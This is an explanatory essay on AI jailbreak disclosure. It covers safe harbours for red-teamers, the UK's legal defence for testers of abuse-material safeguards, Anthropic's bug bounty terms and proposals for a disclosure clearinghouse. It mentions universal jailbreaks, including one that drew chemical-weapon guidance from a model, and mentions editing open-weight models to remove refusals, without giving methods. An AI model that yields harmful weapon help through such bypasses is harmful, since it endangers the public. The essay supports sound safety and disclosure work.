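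The technical promise is harder to keep because the company has to decide whether to close an account before it knows what the person will do with the answers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vet testers and give them traceable access keys. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. A company that rejected this could instead let people whose accounts it had closed appeal, preferably to an independent reviewer.

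For dangerous subjects, vetting seems much better than an appeal. If someone has obtained instructions for a nerve agent, an appeal months later can establish whether they were a researcher but can't take the instructions back. For hate speech or bias, where one more bad answer does little damage, an appeal would be adequate and would exclude fewer people.

As of March 2024, no company had adopted the full proposal. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere offered partial legal safe harbours, mostly for conventional security research, such as breaking into other users' accounts. Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI went furthest, extending its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, although the scope remained somewhat ambiguous.

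Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that existing safe harbours may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because developers often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes.

### When the test itself could be a crime

A company's promise not to sue red-teamers doesn't protect them from criminal prosecution. In the UK, creating or possessing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse is a crime. A developer testing whether its image generator refuses to make them has to ask for one, and may commit an offence if the generator produces it.

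In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that the law blocked companies from testing for child sexual abuse material or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they couldn't find out when their safeguards failed. The need for testing has grown quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The percentage increase in the UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), implies that the charity found about 13 in 2024.

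The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, allows the Secretary of State to create a defence for authorised testers. The government's original clause covered only child abuse material. Hanson's amendments extended it to extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. Including grooming advice matters for chatbots because they can give it without producing an image.

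In November 2025, the government had only proposed this change to Parliament, although DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that it had approved charities and technology companies to carry out these tests. The finished Act doesn't authorise anyone by itself. The Secretary of State has to make regulations and then authorise the testers. The law firm DWF reports in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June. In late August, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked its new offences on AI tools made to generate abuse images as not in force. A company that starts testing before the regulations and its own authorisation are in place takes the same legal risk that Hanson described.

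The UK plan protects people the government has chosen, whereas the safe harbour would protect anyone who followed the rules. The narrower approach makes sense here, since offenders would have an obvious reason to say they were testing. But it lets the government decide who can check these safeguards, so it would help if the regulations let both independent charities and the companies that built the models apply.

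### What happens to a bounty report

A bounty programme gives outsiders permission to attack a model under the company's rules. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out Anthropic's rules as of March 2026. A tester applies, signs a non-disclosure agreement and joins through HackerOne. Anthropic then provides free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current filters, and a set of harmful questions about biology. The tester looks for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to those questions. Testers can submit a report at any time.

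Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It alone decides what qualifies, and it may use or publish the tester's data indefinitely.

Testers may say that the programme exists and that they take part. They may not reveal any jailbreak, even a fixed one, without Anthropic's express consent, and they may not describe the filters or share the questions. The rules set no deadline for a fix and no date after which testers can publish. Secrecy is easy to justify while a jailbreak still works, because one leaked message could help thousands of people misuse the model, but it is harder to justify permanently banning testers from saying that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

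### Is jailbreak disclosure broken?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe three problems with how developers handle jailbreak reports: many developers have no official channel for them, the channels that exist usually demand broad secrecy, and developers grade the reports themselves. Both have a stake in the matter, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored. But most of their claims concern published rules that anyone can check, and Anthropic's rules match their description.

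Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their security programmes. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. They also dispute Google's reason, since some repairs can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports them, although its attackers didn't adapt to the repair.

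SpaceXAI tells people to email its safety team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the team a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them. That is possible, but understaffing could also explain why no one replied.

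By contrast, anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to pressure on Anthropic after the government forced Fable 5 offline. The programme shows that a developer can accept reports on a dangerous subject without requiring permanent secrecy.

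They want other developers to open similar channels all year round and publish how they grade severity. Anthropic's biology bounty already runs continuously, so the main changes there would be to its secrecy and grading. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that receives reports, grades them by one standard, warns every affected developer at once and sets a deadline for repairs. The researcher could then publish and collect a reward, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how long each developer took.

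Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has taken reports of software security flaws and coordinated repairs between companies. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. That process depends on developers choosing to respond.

### Publish it or keep it quiet?

Publishing a jailbreak lets outside experts try it and dispute a developer's claim that it is minor. Other developers can test their own models for it, and customers can see which companies leave problems unfixed. Under a permanent non-disclosure agreement, the public has to rely on the developer's account.

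Publishing a jailbreak can also do more harm than publishing a repaired software flaw, because the same wording may work on several companies' models. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets three companies' models to help with a biological weapon, and reports it through Anthropic's bounty. If she publishes the prompt after Anthropic fixes its model, the other two are exposed. If she keeps to the bounty agreement, she can't warn the other companies without Anthropic's permission, and a criminal who finds the same prompt can keep using it on their models. Anthropic could pass on the warning through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share such information, but outsiders don't know how often they do.

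The researcher should therefore be free to warn every affected developer and the relevant authorities immediately, which shares the details with only the few people who need them. The companies should then get a fixed period to repair the flaw, perhaps a few months as in software security, and an extension only if they can show that they are working on a repair. Without a deadline, a company could keep the finding secret forever by not responding.

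The full prompt shouldn't automatically become public at the deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after the repair but keep the complete prompts and harmful answers confidential. This is sensible, particularly for prompts about weapons, because a published prompt could help someone write a variant that gets past the repair.

Readers can't reproduce a result from a general description of the attack. An independent laboratory could solve much of this problem by rerunning the attack on the old and repaired versions of the model and publishing the success rates.

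The case for secrecy is weaker when the prompt adds little to what attackers already have. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can disable its refusals by editing it, so hiding a jailbreak for it protects few people, even though developers can't repair the downloaded copies. If a jailbreak still works on closed models and gives real help with a weapon, the prompt should stay confidential even after the deadline, but the researcher should be able to name the companies that have failed to fix it.
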